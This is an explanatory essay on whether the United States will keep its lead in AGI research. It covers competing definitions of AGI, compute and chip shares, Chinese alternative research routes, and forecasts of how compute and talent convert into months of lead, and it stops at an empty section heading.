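# Whether the United States will keep its lead in AGI research

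## What the lead is and who is competing for it

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people at most or all mental tasks. People dispute whether any existing system qualifies. American companies build the most capable AI models today, and Chinese companies are some months behind. People often disagree about whether the United States will keep its lead because they mean different things by "AGI" and "lead".

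### What counts as AGI

The physicist Mark Gubrud used the phrase "artificial general intelligence" in a 1997 article about military technology, but for years almost nobody noticed. Huxiu's *GPT-6能力显著提升但业界仍未就AGI达成共识* (2026) recounts that around 2002 a group of researchers including Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind, coined it again as a book title. By then "artificial intelligence" covered chess programs and spam filters, and the group wanted a name for the field's original ambition.

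Gubrud's definition of AGI required systems usable in nearly any industrial or military operation that would otherwise need human intelligence, according to METR's *AGI*, a short survey of definitions. Later definitions dropped physical tasks, as robots kept failing at folding laundry and turning doorknobs. In Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell describes how AGI came to mean mastery of cognitive tasks, and then whatever a person could do at a computer with an internet connection.

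The definitions of AGI now in use fall between two extremes. The less demanding one requires a system to do everything an average person can do at an office desk. The online forum essay *If your AGI definition excludes most humans it sucks* defends a version of this definition, in which "strong AGI" can do everything the average person can do on a computer. It argues that people are the standard example of general intelligence, so a definition that nearly every person would fail must be flawed.

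Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, says AGI must have the full range of human cognitive abilities. He told Big Technology, a technology publication, that this includes the creativity of the most admired scientists and artists. *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (Kanchwala, 2026) describes his proposed test, which is to train a system only on what people knew up to 1911 and see whether it can derive general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915.

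Legg treats the two definitions of AGI as stages. His "minimal AGI" can do the cognitive tasks that most people typically do, and his "full AGI" covers all of human cognition. He expects full AGI three to six years after minimal AGI, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*. If he is right, one country could be first to minimal AGI and another could still be first to full AGI, which is what Hassabis means by AGI.

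Many definitions fall in between. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". *A Definition of AGI*, by Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, uses a well-educated adult as the standard. Other definitions use different kinds of measures. François Chollet, who created the ARC series of reasoning tests, focuses on how efficiently a system learns, and Anthropic's definition, according to Huxiu, is about speeding up scientific research. The psychologist Alison Gopnik rejects attempts to define AGI, arguing that different cognitive abilities trade off against each other and that no single general intelligence exists in people or machines.

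OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. Its president, Greg Brockman, said that for him personally "we're there", and Jensen Huang, who runs the chip designer Nvidia, said that AGI had arrived. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither man named a definition or a test, and that researchers have no generally accepted test. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google thinks AI passed the threshold years ago, with the first systems that could handle open-ended language. Joscha Bach, an early AGI researcher, replies that a truly general system would not need to consume the entire internet to learn. Both give their views in Musser's *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* (2026), where Agüera y Arcas also distinguishes how general a system is from how good it is, which the debate tends to confuse (a pocket calculator, for example, is superhuman but narrow).

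Astra's record doesn't settle the matter even under the desk definition. On ARC-AGI-3, a test in which a system must work out the rules of unfamiliar environments without instructions, Astra needed fewer actions than the median person on 96 per cent of levels. But the length of task it can do alone drops from 12 hours to 70 minutes when the required success rate rises from 50 to 80 per cent, Huxiu reports. An AI system that ran a small San Francisco shop by itself probably did worse than an average manager would have. It fell behind on the rent, approved leave indiscriminately and lost $62,000 in four months, according to the same article.

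### How a frontier model is made

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. Today's leading systems are built on large language models (LLMs), neural networks that engineers train to predict text and then train further to answer, reason and act. A neural network is a mathematical function whose behaviour depends on billions or trillions of adjustable numbers, called parameters.

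AGI research requires computing power, or compute, which comes from chips. Companies such as Nvidia design the chips, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes the best of them, and AI developers buy or rent enormous numbers of them, housed in data centres. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) ranks access to compute as the most important ingredient of AI. Anthropic is not neutral, since it competes with Chinese developers and supports export controls, the US and allied limits on selling advanced chips and chipmaking machines to China.

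Next the developer gathers text, computer code and images, far more than a person could read in many lifetimes. In the first stage of training, the network takes in a passage and produces a probability for every possible next word (strictly, the next fragment of a word). The training software compares this prediction with the word that actually follows. The error is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave that word, so a confident wrong prediction produces a large error and a confident right one almost none. The software then adjusts each parameter slightly to lower the error, and repeats the process across trillions of words. Agüera y Arcas argues that this training yields broad ability because predicting text well takes considerable knowledge of the world as well as grammar.

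Scaling means improving models mainly by using more computing power, more data and larger networks. By a common rule of thumb, training a network on text takes six arithmetic operations per parameter for each word fragment, so doubling both the size of the network and the amount of text takes four times the compute.

Further training turns the text predictor into something people can use. Staff write examples of good answers, and raters compare the model's attempts. The developer also uses reinforcement learning, which involves giving the model many problems with checkable solutions, often in mathematics and programming, and adjusting its parameters to make successful attempts more likely. The developer then tests the model's ability and safety before releasing it. The leading American developers mostly keep the parameters of their best models on their own servers and sell access. Anyone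 can download and run the trained parameters of an open-weight model, and the strongest open-weight models now come from China.

Better ideas can replace some hardware. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, a Chinese model of September 2026, has 552 billion parameters but uses as few as 8 to 16 billion of them for each word fragment (Peng, 2026, *DeepSeek Ships V4.1-Flash, Enflame Goes Public, and Anthropic's New Accusation*). Using under 3 per cent of the network reduces the arithmetic accordingly. Finding such designs takes talented researchers, who also need compute because they usually test an idea by training a model with it. *Why America Wins*, by AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, puts OpenAI's spending on compute at six times its spending on labour and treats the ratio as a sign that compute matters more. That inference is a little hasty, since a company may spend heavily on something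 merely because it is expensive. Money can buy both compute and labour, as long as someone is willing to sell the chips.

### Three meanings of "lead"

A country may be ahead because its companies have the best released model, because they have the best unreleased model or method, or because it has the greatest capacity to produce the next advance. It can lead in one of these ways without leading in the others.

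Outsiders can observe the best released model fairly well, because anyone with an account can try it and independent testers publish rankings. But scores can depend heavily on the software that connects a model to the test. AGI Society reports that the organisers of ARC-AGI-3 measured Astra at 62.7 per cent with their standard software and at 99.9 per cent with software that preserved the model's reasoning from one request to the next. A gap of a few points between an American and a Chinese model therefore means little.

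Outsiders can see little of what companies hold back. In September 2026 OpenAI disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. According to OpenAI, as relayed by AGI Society, an internal model more capable than Astra generated the proposed proof, and Astra then formalised and verified it. If that account is right, OpenAI was further along that month than its products showed. Outsiders could not tell how much further, or what Chinese developers had not yet released.

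Methods are harder to keep secret than models. Rivals read each other's papers and technical documentation, question each other's models and hire each other's staff, and AI Futures Project thinks this leakage explains why the big companies in both countries are within about a year of one another. Some methods presumably stay secret for a while, but outsiders learn which ones only afterwards. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, says that AGI itself might emerge without any discrete or observable moment, so governments could be unsure who had it. Its recommendations include a technically sophisticated way for the US government to track the inputs to AGI.

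Those inputs are also the best evidence of a country's capacity to produce the next advance, but outsiders can't measure them precisely. AI Futures Project estimated that in 2024 the United States had about 75 per cent of the world's advanced AI chips and China about 15 per cent, or five to one. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, a blog essay of November 2025, put the ratio of total computing power at ten to one and growing. The US advantage may have grown between the two dates, but some of the difference surely comes from different ways of counting.

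Other inputs favour China. In January 2025, the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American policy group, judged in its *Memos to the President* that the United States led in the performance of frontier models "for now", but that China was better organised to pursue AGI. China also generated about twice as much electricity as the United States in 2022, some 8,950 terawatt-hours against 4,439, and data centres need a great deal of it.

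Counts of chips and power stations don't measure ideas. If the next advance comes from a method that a few people at a university are working on now, these counts won't reveal it beforehand. A forecast of who will lead in five years is a claim about capacity, but the evidence people cite most often is a ranking of models already released.

### The competitors

As of December 2026, the strongest American models come from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The independent tester Artificial Analysis ranked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 first in *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* (November 2026), and on 17 November it placed OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra second. Google's current model is Gemini 4. Meta and SpaceXAI, the maker of Grok, also build frontier models. ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026) lists the main Chinese developers as Moonshot AI, DeepSeek, Z.ai and the technology group Alibaba.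 DeepSeek's R1 model upset stock markets in January 2025. In July 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3 briefly ranked third in the world and Alibaba previewed Qwen3.8-Max. Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in August. DeepSeek has since added V4.1-Flash, and Moonshot has added Kimi K3.1 Pro, which The Rundown AI compared with other coding models in *Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (December 2026).

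Countries other than the United States and China seldom figure as contenders. JPMorganChase's *Beyond the Benchmarks* (2026) treats the contest as fundamentally one between those two, and the distribution of chips largely explains why. AI Futures Project estimates that all other countries together had about 10 per cent of advanced chips in 2024. Some of these countries are important suppliers. Taiwan makes the best chips, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the most advanced machines for printing them. Discussion in Europe is largely about how to cope with AGI that others build. In *Europe and the geopolitics of AGI*, Negele, Juijn and colleagues (2025) think AGI could plausibly emerge between 2030 and 2040 or earlier, and they urge Europe to adopt a preparedness plan.

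It is unclear whether China is racing the United States to build AGI. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told a US congressional committee in April 2026 that Chinese policymakers are not aiming for AGI and want to use AI as a general-purpose technology (Chan 2026, *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*). The Shanghai scholar Lu Chuanying writes that China's strategic documents do not explicitly use the concept of AGI (Lu 2026, *A Comparative Study of the Divergent Paths to Artificial General Intelligence*). However, SCSP counts two Chinese national programmes that openly aim to achieve AGI, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence. CNAS finds that AGI is becoming a higher priority for Beijing but is not the central goal that it is in Silicon Valley. Chinese companies could overtake American ones even if AGI is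 not Beijing's stated goal.

Three positions on the American lead follow from these disagreements. The first is that the United States will lose it because American money goes overwhelmingly to scaling LLMs and too little to other research that may produce the next advance. The second is that the United States will stay ahead through fast progress, built on more compute than China can obtain. The third is that leadership in AGI is the wrong aim, and that a country does better to pursue another, such as spreading useful AI through its economy.

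## The case that misdirected money is costing the United States its lead

People who think misdirected money will cost the United States its lead are making an argument about portfolios. An investor who puts everything into one company does very well if it succeeds and very badly if it fails, and they believe American AI has taken that risk with LLMs. Their argument runs as follows:

1. AGI may need ideas that scaling LLMs will not supply.
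2. American money goes overwhelmingly to scaling LLMs.
3. China funds several routes to AGI at once.
4. So if the missing idea lies outside LLMs, China is likelier to find it.

Someone can accept this argument and still expect LLMs to succeed. Let *p* be the probability that scaling LLMs is enough for AGI, *a* the American chance of being first if it is enough, and *b* the American chance if it isn't. The overall American chance is then *pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*, which is 0.75 with invented values of 0.7 for *p*, 0.9 for *a* and 0.4 for *b*. Moving money from scaling to other research would presumably lower *a* and raise *b*. This raises the overall chance if *b* rises by more than *p*/(1 − *p*) times the fall in *a*, or about 2.3 times with these numbers. That is a demanding condition but perhaps a realistic one, since another billion dollars may achieve much more in a neglected field than in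 data centres, though nobody knows which neglected field to choose.

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award and was Meta's chief AI scientist until November 2025, is probably the best-known person to argue this way. In a January 2026 interview, published by DT Next as *AI pioneer warns the tech ‘herd’ is marching into a dead end*, he complained of a "herd effect" that has everyone in Silicon Valley working on the same thing, and said that more creative Chinese companies could reach the goal first. In a talk reported by Brown University (2026), he said that an industry with hundreds of billions of dollars invested is counting on LLMs to reach human level. He would rather build world models, which predict the results of actions and use those predictions to plan. His new company, AMI Labs, works on world models, so he has a commercial interest in this argument.

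Llion Jones, one of the inventors of the transformer, the network design behind nearly all LLMs, thinks record spending has narrowed AI research. He blames investors' demands for returns and researchers' scramble to stand out in a crowded field. Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University and a longtime critic of LLMs, cites Jones's remarks in *Could China devastate the US without firing a shot?* to support his own complaint that America has not diversified its AI industry intellectually.

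### What Chinese scientists object to

Most of the evidence about China comes from William Hannas, formerly the CIA's senior expert on open Chinese sources, and his colleagues at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). *Chinese Critiques of Large Language Models* (Hannas, Chang and colleagues, 2025) collects public statements by leading scientists at China's top AI institutes and finds a great deal of doubt that LLMs alone can reach AGI. It warns of an LLM "monoculture" and the risk that Western developers could not switch quickly to other approaches if LLMs disappoint.

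A few of these scientists think LLMs are a dead end. Zhu Songchun, a former UCLA professor who runs the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, compares China's achievements with LLMs to climbing Everest when the goal is the moon. He says LLMs are uninterpretable, may leak data, lack a cognitive architecture, and can't reason causally or mathematically. Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences believes that AI has to mirror the human brain's structure and evolution. He is building a system from spiking neural networks, whose artificial neurons communicate through timed pulses, as biological neurons do.

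Most of the others regard LLMs as incomplete. Tang Jie, the founder of Z.ai, thinks that scaling "still has a long way to go" but that human-level AI must also be embodied, learning by acting in the physical world, for example in a robot. Zhang Yaqin of Tsinghua University says LLMs compute inefficiently, don't truly understand the physical world and break their input into fragments. He would combine them with physical laws and structured stores of knowledge. Huang Tiejun, who founded the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, expects AGI to come from combining statistical models with embodiment and with brain-inspired AI, which copies features of biological brains. Xu Bo and Pu Muming, both of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, point out that engineers enlarge artificial networks by adding neurons, layers and connections, while the brain has many types of neuron, selective wiring and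 specialised modules. They would use learning rules closer to biology to improve or replace backpropagation, the computationally demanding procedure that works out how to adjust each parameter during training.

If LLMs are a dead end, most American spending on them is wasted as far as AGI is concerned. If they are incomplete but still one component of AGI, the United States already leads in that component, and China would need a large enough advantage in the others to make up for it.

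Hannas and colleagues also looked for these doubts in the technical literature. They searched for papers from 2021 onwards, mainly by Chinese authors, that mention both LLMs and AGI. They found 78, discarded 15 as off topic, and picked out 24 of the remaining 63 as examples of work on the problems that keep LLMs from being general. The proposed remedies included extra modules, brain-like structures and new kinds of chips.

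This is weaker evidence than it looks. Zhu is an author of six of the 24 papers, and several others are about improving LLMs, through more efficient fine-tuning or better prompting, rather than replacing them. Hannas and colleagues also didn't run the same search on American papers, so the result can't show that Chinese researchers doubt LLMs more than American ones do. In the United States, LeCun and Marcus have objections much like Zhu's.

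Some of the objections have also become less convincing. In January 2025 Hannas and colleagues wrote that LLMs had no explicit mechanism for reasoning. By September 2026 OpenAI had disclosed a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem that one of its models generated, which is hard to reconcile with Zhu's complaint about mathematics. Success in mathematics doesn't answer the objections about the physical world or about learning continuously from experience.

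### What China is building in Wuhan and elsewhere

China's most ambitious attempt at an alternative is in Wuhan. *Wuhan's AI Development* (Hannas, Chang and Chou, 2025) describes two projects there. In May 2021 the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation, Huawei and a local development zone announced a platform for bringing AI into the city's factories, laboratories and businesses. The computing centre behind it reportedly served 300 companies by September 2024. In November 2022 Peking University set up an institute in the same zone, with Zhu as chief scientist, to build a "large-scale social simulator".

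The simulator's developers say it combines data from individuals, groups and public services in a virtual society of millions of people. Officials could test a decision in the simulation and see its long-term effects before carrying it out in the city. Zhu presented version 1.0 in October 2024 and listed monitoring population flows among its uses. In January 2025, China's main science-funding agency included simulations of this general kind in its guide for AGI research.

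This matters for AGI because an AI system working throughout a city constantly receives new data and can observe the results of its actions, whereas an LLM learns from a fixed collection of text. The city system's developers expect it to become more capable as people use it, and then more useful. Zhu also wants to build in values that would motivate the system to explore. Hannas and colleagues observe that these would be the Communist Party's values, and they find it hard to imagine an outcome consistent with Western freedoms.

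Much of this evidence consists of announcements by the people running the projects, who have an incentive to impress their funders. None of it shows the simulator acquiring general abilities. Simulating a population is also a different task from understanding the physical world, which Tang and Zhang Yaqin say LLMs can't do. The main product of the Institute of Automation's part of the project is Zidong Taichu, a large model with a claimed 100 billion parameters, so the Chinese alternative overlaps considerably with the American method.

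Robots are a more conventional form of embodied AI. *China's Embodied AI* (Hannas, Chang and colleagues, 2025) lists government plans and research centres across the country. Beijing's February 2025 plan, for example, calls for about 10,000 embodied robots and an industrial cluster worth 100 billion yuan ($13.8 billion) by 2027. Robots on a network could share what each has learned, and the physical world offers more data than anyone could write down. But Hannas and colleagues concede that embodiment will not automatically lead to AGI and that much of the research may just produce better robots.

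In their report on Chinese critiques, Hannas and colleagues suggest that China could repeat its success with solar panels. Government decisions around 2000 prompted investment that led to China making at least 75 per cent of the world's supply. The comparison gives their case little support, because solar cells already worked in 2000 and China came to dominate the market by making them more efficient and producing them at enormous scale. That is closer to what American companies are now doing with LLMs than to a search for an unknown idea.

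### How widely China spreads its money

Chinese policy does call for several routes to AGI. *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement*, by Zilan Qian, reports that the Five-Year Plan of March 2026 calls for exploring pathways toward AGI and encourages work in fields including embodied AI and "swarm intelligence". This seems to contradict Lu Chuanying's statement that China's strategic documents don't explicitly use the concept of AGI. Part of the disagreement is about translation, because the Chinese term can also mean general-purpose AI. Qian argues that the plan must mean AGI, since it lists general-purpose large models separately. Hannas and Chang tell Kuo in *Chinese Artificial General Intelligence* that Chinese authors use the Chinese and English terms interchangeably.

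It is less clear that anyone in Beijing is directing the effort. Johnson (2025) describes state institutions, elite laboratories and companies mobilised together. Qian describes a movement from below, in which scientists present their AGI research as a contribution to the government's economic goals, and calls Beijing "AGI-curious, not AGI-pilled". Qian also suggests that a chip shortage gives Chinese researchers a reason to favour theories of AGI in which compute is not decisive. If so, some of the variety that Hannas admires is a response to American export controls. Z.ai, MiniMax and Moonshot are all investing heavily in coding agents, LLM systems that write software, as the American companies are.

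The only estimate of how China divides the money is rough. Hannas told The Washington Times (2025) that 30 to 40 per cent of Chinese government spending on AGI may go to alternatives to large models. He based this on the number of funding items in government documents, so a small grant counts as much as a large one. The estimate also leaves out private companies, and Hannas said that nobody knows the true figures.

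Even if Chinese companies spend a larger share of their AI budgets on other methods, they may still spend less money on them than American companies do. Chan told Congress that four American companies plan to spend $650 billion in 2026, while Alibaba plans to invest about $53 billion in AI over three years. If the four spent only 5 per cent of that sum on other methods, they would spend $32.5 billion, nearly twice Alibaba's planned average yearly spending on all AI. Advocates of the argument therefore need evidence about the amounts spent as well as the shares, and they have so far supplied very little.

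Chinese insiders disagree about how willing their country is to try risky approaches to AI. In Caixin's *China's Strategy to Win the AI Race* (2026), a commentator claims that leading researchers everywhere are quietly abandoning scaling and that China is preparing for an era after language models. Leaders of China's AI companies sounded less confident at a Beijing summit in January 2026, where the speakers included Tang and the head of Moonshot, according to ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* (2026). Caixin's *AI Industry at a Turning Point as Chatbots Hit Their Limits* (2026) reported that speakers warned the gap with the best closed American models was still wide and could grow. An account of the summit on Longport concluded that China most lacks tolerance for uncertainty and needs to put resources into new paradigms that may fail. Hannas and colleagues say almost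 the same about American investors. Perhaps China's state institutes pursue risky approaches but its companies don't, in which case the two countries are more alike than the portfolio argument assumes.

### Wrong method or too little basic research

Critics of American funding often conflate the complaint that private money backs the wrong method with the complaint that public money for basic research is too small.

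In *The US must step up its artificial general intelligence game*, a spring 2025 opinion piece in the Washington Examiner, the economist and AI entrepreneur Sebastien Laye grants that the United States is very strong in chips, data centres and commercial deployment. But he thinks compute is only about half of what AGI requires, a figure for which he gives no calculation. He thinks the other half, which he considers neglected, consists of radically new algorithms and systems that represent the physical world accurately. The new algorithms could be brain-inspired designs, for example, or a return to symbolic AI, which reasons with explicit rules.

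Laye wants the government to pay for research at the laboratories of the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of America's university science. He also wants money for the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which backs high-risk military research, for the AI Safety Institute (since renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation), and for "moonshot" projects that would complement commercial models. He would also like the government to organise a nationwide effort, which is slightly at odds with his remark that a few brilliant people in a garage in Silicon Valley or Bengaluru could overtake the leaders. If he is right about that, many small grants would probably do more good than a national plan.

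Public funding for basic research could be too low even if LLMs are the right route to AGI. A company can't keep all the benefits of a basic discovery, because its rivals can read the published paper, so private investors tend to spend too little on this kind of work. Raj Korpan's complaint in Brookings' *What to make of the Trump administration’s AI Action Plan* doesn't depend on a view of LLMs either. He says the 2025 plan gives the NSF sweeping new duties while the administration guts the agency.

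Private investors could be backing the wrong method while the government funds plenty of basic research. The White House's *2025 AI Action Plan* promises a new national strategy for AI research, and CSET notes that it calls for priority investment to keep American leadership in discovering new AI paradigms. The NSF has announced new institutes for foundational AI (*Statement from NSF Chief of Staff Brian Stone*). Even if Congress funded all of this generously, investors could keep putting hundreds of billions of dollars into a method that doesn't lead to AGI. They could correct that without an act of Congress by backing companies like LeCun's.

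In a commentary on opinion pieces by Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, and the retired general Jack Shanahan, CSET recommends that the United States adopt several approaches to AI and back them with national resources. Evidence that LLMs have limits supports adopting several approaches, but the call for national resources needs separate evidence that private companies won't pay for those approaches.

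Marcus's argument of July 2026 would hold even if LLMs did lead to AGI. In *China catches up*, he gives three objections to LLMs. They are inefficient, because developers must train them on the entire internet to approximate intelligence. They are too unreliable for companies to charge premium prices. Rivals can also copy them easily, which leads to price wars. A few weeks later Moonshot announced Kimi K3, which he considered roughly as good as the best American models. In *China has all but caught up*, he blames the United States for going "all-in" on a single technology that others could copy, and expects a tie rather than a Chinese victory. He would prefer to develop new forms of AI for science and medicine, ideally through an international laboratory modelled on CERN, the European centre for particle physics.

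Marcus's financial predictions have been less accurate. He found it hard to see how Anthropic and OpenAI could reach trillion-dollar stock market listings, but Anthropic went public that November and ended its first day worth roughly $1.75 trillion, as the Associated Press reported in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (November 2026). He made a stronger point in January 2025, when he wrote that technical leads now last months or even weeks, and this creates a problem for Hannas's argument. If it is also true of whatever replaces LLMs, China would gain little by finding the replacement first, because American companies would soon copy it. A Chinese lead would last longer if AGI depended on things that are slow to copy, such as factories full of robots and the data they collect. Qian thinks China's manufacturing base could give it such an advantage.

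### Whether American companies could change course

The immediate reply to the portfolio argument is that American companies can switch methods quickly and use their compute for most of the methods they might switch to. World models and robot controllers are usually neural networks too, trained on the same kinds of chips. China's humanoid robot industry depends on Nvidia's chips and software, according to MERICS's *Embodied AI*. American companies have also begun to hedge. Google DeepMind and World Labs are both building world models, as Qian notes. If a Chinese laboratory published the missing idea tomorrow, American companies could probably test it at a larger scale than the laboratory could.

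Waiting may also be sensible while the alternatives are uncertain. Subbarao Kambhampati, an AI researcher at Arizona State University, told LeCun's interviewer that he agrees LLMs are not a path to true intelligence. But he pointed out that they are increasingly useful in lucrative work such as programming, and that LeCun's newer methods are unproven.

The reply is less convincing about people than about chips. A company can reassign a data centre in weeks, but training a specialist in a neglected field takes years, and someone has to fund the field in the meantime. Hannas and colleagues say that the dominance of commercial LLMs has already made it harder for American academics to pursue other approaches, and they quote François Chollet's remark that LLMs "sucked the oxygen out of the room".

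An advantage in compute might not carry over either, if the missing idea runs on different hardware. One of the 24 Chinese papers describes a chip that computes with light. Bijan and Saied Tadayon, who run a small American company called Z Advanced Computing, told The Washington Times that their brain-inspired image software never needs the kind of servers that export controls restrict. They also said that a Chinese official offered them $30 million in 2018 for a fifth of the company if it moved to China. They refused, and have since done more than $2 million of work with the US Air Force.

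These weaknesses in the reply justify a programme, but a smaller one than most of the critics want. Keeping some researchers at work on each serious alternative would cost very little next to $650 billion, and it would help American companies recognise and copy a foreign discovery sooner. The government wouldn't have to guess which alternative will succeed, and the companies could keep building data centres.

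## The case that fast progress will keep the United States ahead

People who expect the United States to stay ahead argue that compute decides who has the best AI, that the United States and its allies control most of the supply, and that AGI will arrive before China can make enough advanced chips of its own. This argument depends on timing as much as on chips. An American advantage in compute that lasts until 2032 would help a lot if AGI arrived in 2028, but very little if it arrived in 2038.

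Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made an early and influential version of this argument in his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*. He expected automated AI research, in which AI systems invent and test better AI, to lead quickly to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person. He argued that a country that got there a year or two before its rivals would have a decisive military advantage. He compared this to the 1991 Gulf War, in which a coalition with weapons 20 to 30 years more advanced than Iraq's won the ground war in 100 hours. He wanted the United States and its allies to have a lead of about two years, so that they could slow down at dangerous moments without being overtaken.

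Aschenbrenner was less sure than later writers that chips would secure such a lead. He thought China could manage with chips made by a 7-nanometre process, the one Nvidia used for its A100, because making the chips is a small part of the cost of a data centre. He put manufacturing at under 20 per cent of the price of an Nvidia chip, and chips at 50 to 60 per cent of the cost of a data centre, so tripling the manufacturing cost would make the data centre at most about a quarter more expensive. He expected electricity to be a tighter limit than chips, and China adds generating capacity much faster than the United States does. He thought the American lead rested largely on methods, which might in a few years be worth as much as a tenfold or even hundredfold increase in compute. He also thought China could easily steal those methods unless American companies greatly improved their security.

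### How a share of the world's chips becomes a lead in months

AI Futures Project relies much more on chips. *Why America Wins* (2025) defends the group's scenario *AI 2027*, in which China stays three to six months behind through 2028 despite stealing American methods and models. The argument starts from the American share of the world's advanced chips, which is 75 per cent against China's 15. Carnegie Endowment (2026) similarly puts almost three-quarters of the world's advanced AI computing clusters in the United States as of May 2025.

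The AI Futures Project expected these shares to stay about the same through 2027. According to public reports, Chinese companies spent about a quarter as much on AI chips as American ones in 2025, and the project estimated that export controls made their compute about 60 per cent more expensive. Together, these figures imply that Chinese companies bought less than a sixth as much compute as American ones.

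But companies train models, and each has only part of its country's compute. According to AI Futures Project, Google had about 15 per cent of the world's advanced compute, OpenAI 5 to 10 per cent and DeepSeek barely 1 per cent. In its scenario, China starts pooling its chips in 2026 until a single national project has 10 per cent of the world's compute. The leading American project then has 15 to 20 per cent, only 1.5 to 2 times as much.

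Most of the fall from a five-to-one ratio comes from the assumption that China pools its chips and the United States doesn't. If the United States also put two-thirds of its chips into one project, that project would have 50 per cent of the world's compute and the ratio would return to five to one. AI Futures Project calls its assumptions conservative, and so far they have been. Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai were still building rival models in the second half of 2026, and Huawei's data centre at Horinger has about 7 per cent of the computing capacity of the largest American one, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*.

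Scott Alexander, who helped write *AI 2027*, estimates that a tenfold advantage in compute is worth one to two years. If equal multiples of compute are always worth equal amounts of time, an advantage of *R* to one is worth log₁₀(*R*) times 12 to 24 months. An advantage of 1.5 or 2 to one then gives a lead of about two to seven months, close to the three to six months in the *AI 2027* scenario, and five to one gives about 8 to 17 months. AI Futures Project doesn't make this calculation, and Alexander's conversion rate is a rough judgement, but the result suggests that the scenario's short lead is consistent with a large national advantage in chips.

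Even this conversion may give total compute too much weight. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) observes that American companies used only a fraction of their compute to train frontier models. A country with fewer chips can use a larger share of them for training and still produce a competitive model. That leaves it less compute for serving customers, trying different approaches and supporting a variety of AI companies. If RAND is right, the United States could have a very large lead in compute but only a small lead in the quality of its best released model. Compute would matter more for producing the next advance, since that depends on how many ideas researchers can test.

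### Whether talent could make up for compute

China has four times America's population and produces twice as many PhDs in science and engineering, which could give it an advantage in research. AI Futures Project replies that the United States attracts researchers from all over the world and that companies in both countries constantly learn each other's methods. It also thinks the United States is probably ahead in methods. DeepSeek's R1 seemed to be evidence against this, because early reports said it cost only $6 million to train. AI Futures Project cites a later estimate of $1.6 billion and says DeepSeek bought many chips just before the export controls took effect. The smaller figure probably covers a single training run and the larger one the company's hardware, but DeepSeek clearly had far more compute than $6 million suggests.

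The group's most ambitious reply is that compute limits what talent can achieve. Testing an idea usually means training a model, so extra researchers soon end up waiting for chips. The group estimates that if AI systems multiplied the research workforce by 1,000, each of them as good as the best human researchers, progress would be only 25 times faster. It concludes that a Chinese talent advantage of two to four times "barely even registers".

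An increase in talent that looks negligible beside a thousandfold one could still speed up research considerably. AI Futures Project estimates that a thousandfold increase in talent would make research 25 times as fast, but gives no formula relating the two. The simplest assumption is that speed is a power of talent, so that multiplying talent by *T* multiplies speed by *T*^α. Then 1,000^α = 25, which makes α equal to ln 25 / ln 1,000, or about 0.47. On this assumption, twice the talent makes research 1.4 times as fast, and four times the talent makes it 1.9 times as fast, so a country with a fourfold advantage would make nearly two years' progress in one.

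The estimate of 25 is very uncertain. Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025), in *Takeoff Forecast*, based it on informal surveys and their own guesses. Six AI safety researchers estimated how fast they would work with a tenth of their compute, and their median answer was 60 per cent of their current speed. Kokotajlo and Lifland lowered this to 40 per cent because frontier research needs more compute than most safety research. They then extrapolated that researchers who work 30 times faster, and so have a thirtieth of the compute per hour of their own work, would work at 22 per cent of full efficiency. Progress would then be about seven times faster.

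They guessed that having 30 times as many of these researchers would speed up progress by another factor of three, and that making all of them as good as the best would speed it up by a factor of 2.5. They reduced the total because copies of one AI system would share its blind spots, which gave a factor of 26, with a 90 per cent range of 8 to 139. Over that range, four times the talent would make research between 1.5 and 2.7 times as fast. They later added a disclaimer that the forecast relies substantially on intuitive judgement.

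China's advantage would be in having more researchers, not faster or better ones, so the fairest figure to use is the guess that 30 times as many workers triple the speed. This lowers the exponent to 0.32. The survey answer about compute, that a tenth of the compute leaves 40 per cent of the speed, gives an exponent for compute of about 0.40. The table uses these exponents to compare the two countries' possible advantages.

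| Advantage | Assumed exponent | Speed of research |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 times the talent, from the overall estimate | 0.47 | 1.4 to 1.9 times |
| 2 to 4 times as many researchers, nothing else changed | 0.32 | 1.3 to 1.6 times |
| 1.5 to 2 times the compute | 0.40 | 1.2 to 1.3 times |
| 5 times the compute | 0.40 | 1.9 times |

On the group's figures, a Chinese project with four times as many researchers would find new methods faster than an American project with twice the compute. With five times the compute, the American project would be faster. The exponent of 0.32 may understate how much extra researchers would help China, because Kokotajlo and Lifland were estimating the effect of adding workers to a company whose sped-up researchers were already very short of compute.

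The United States could still win. The table leaves out a second use of compute, which is training a larger model with the methods a company already has. AI Futures Project also isn't sure which country has more talent, and grants China the advantage only for the sake of argument. But if China does have several times as many good researchers, the group can't dismiss them by pointing to the compute bottleneck.

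### Anthropic's two scenarios for 2028

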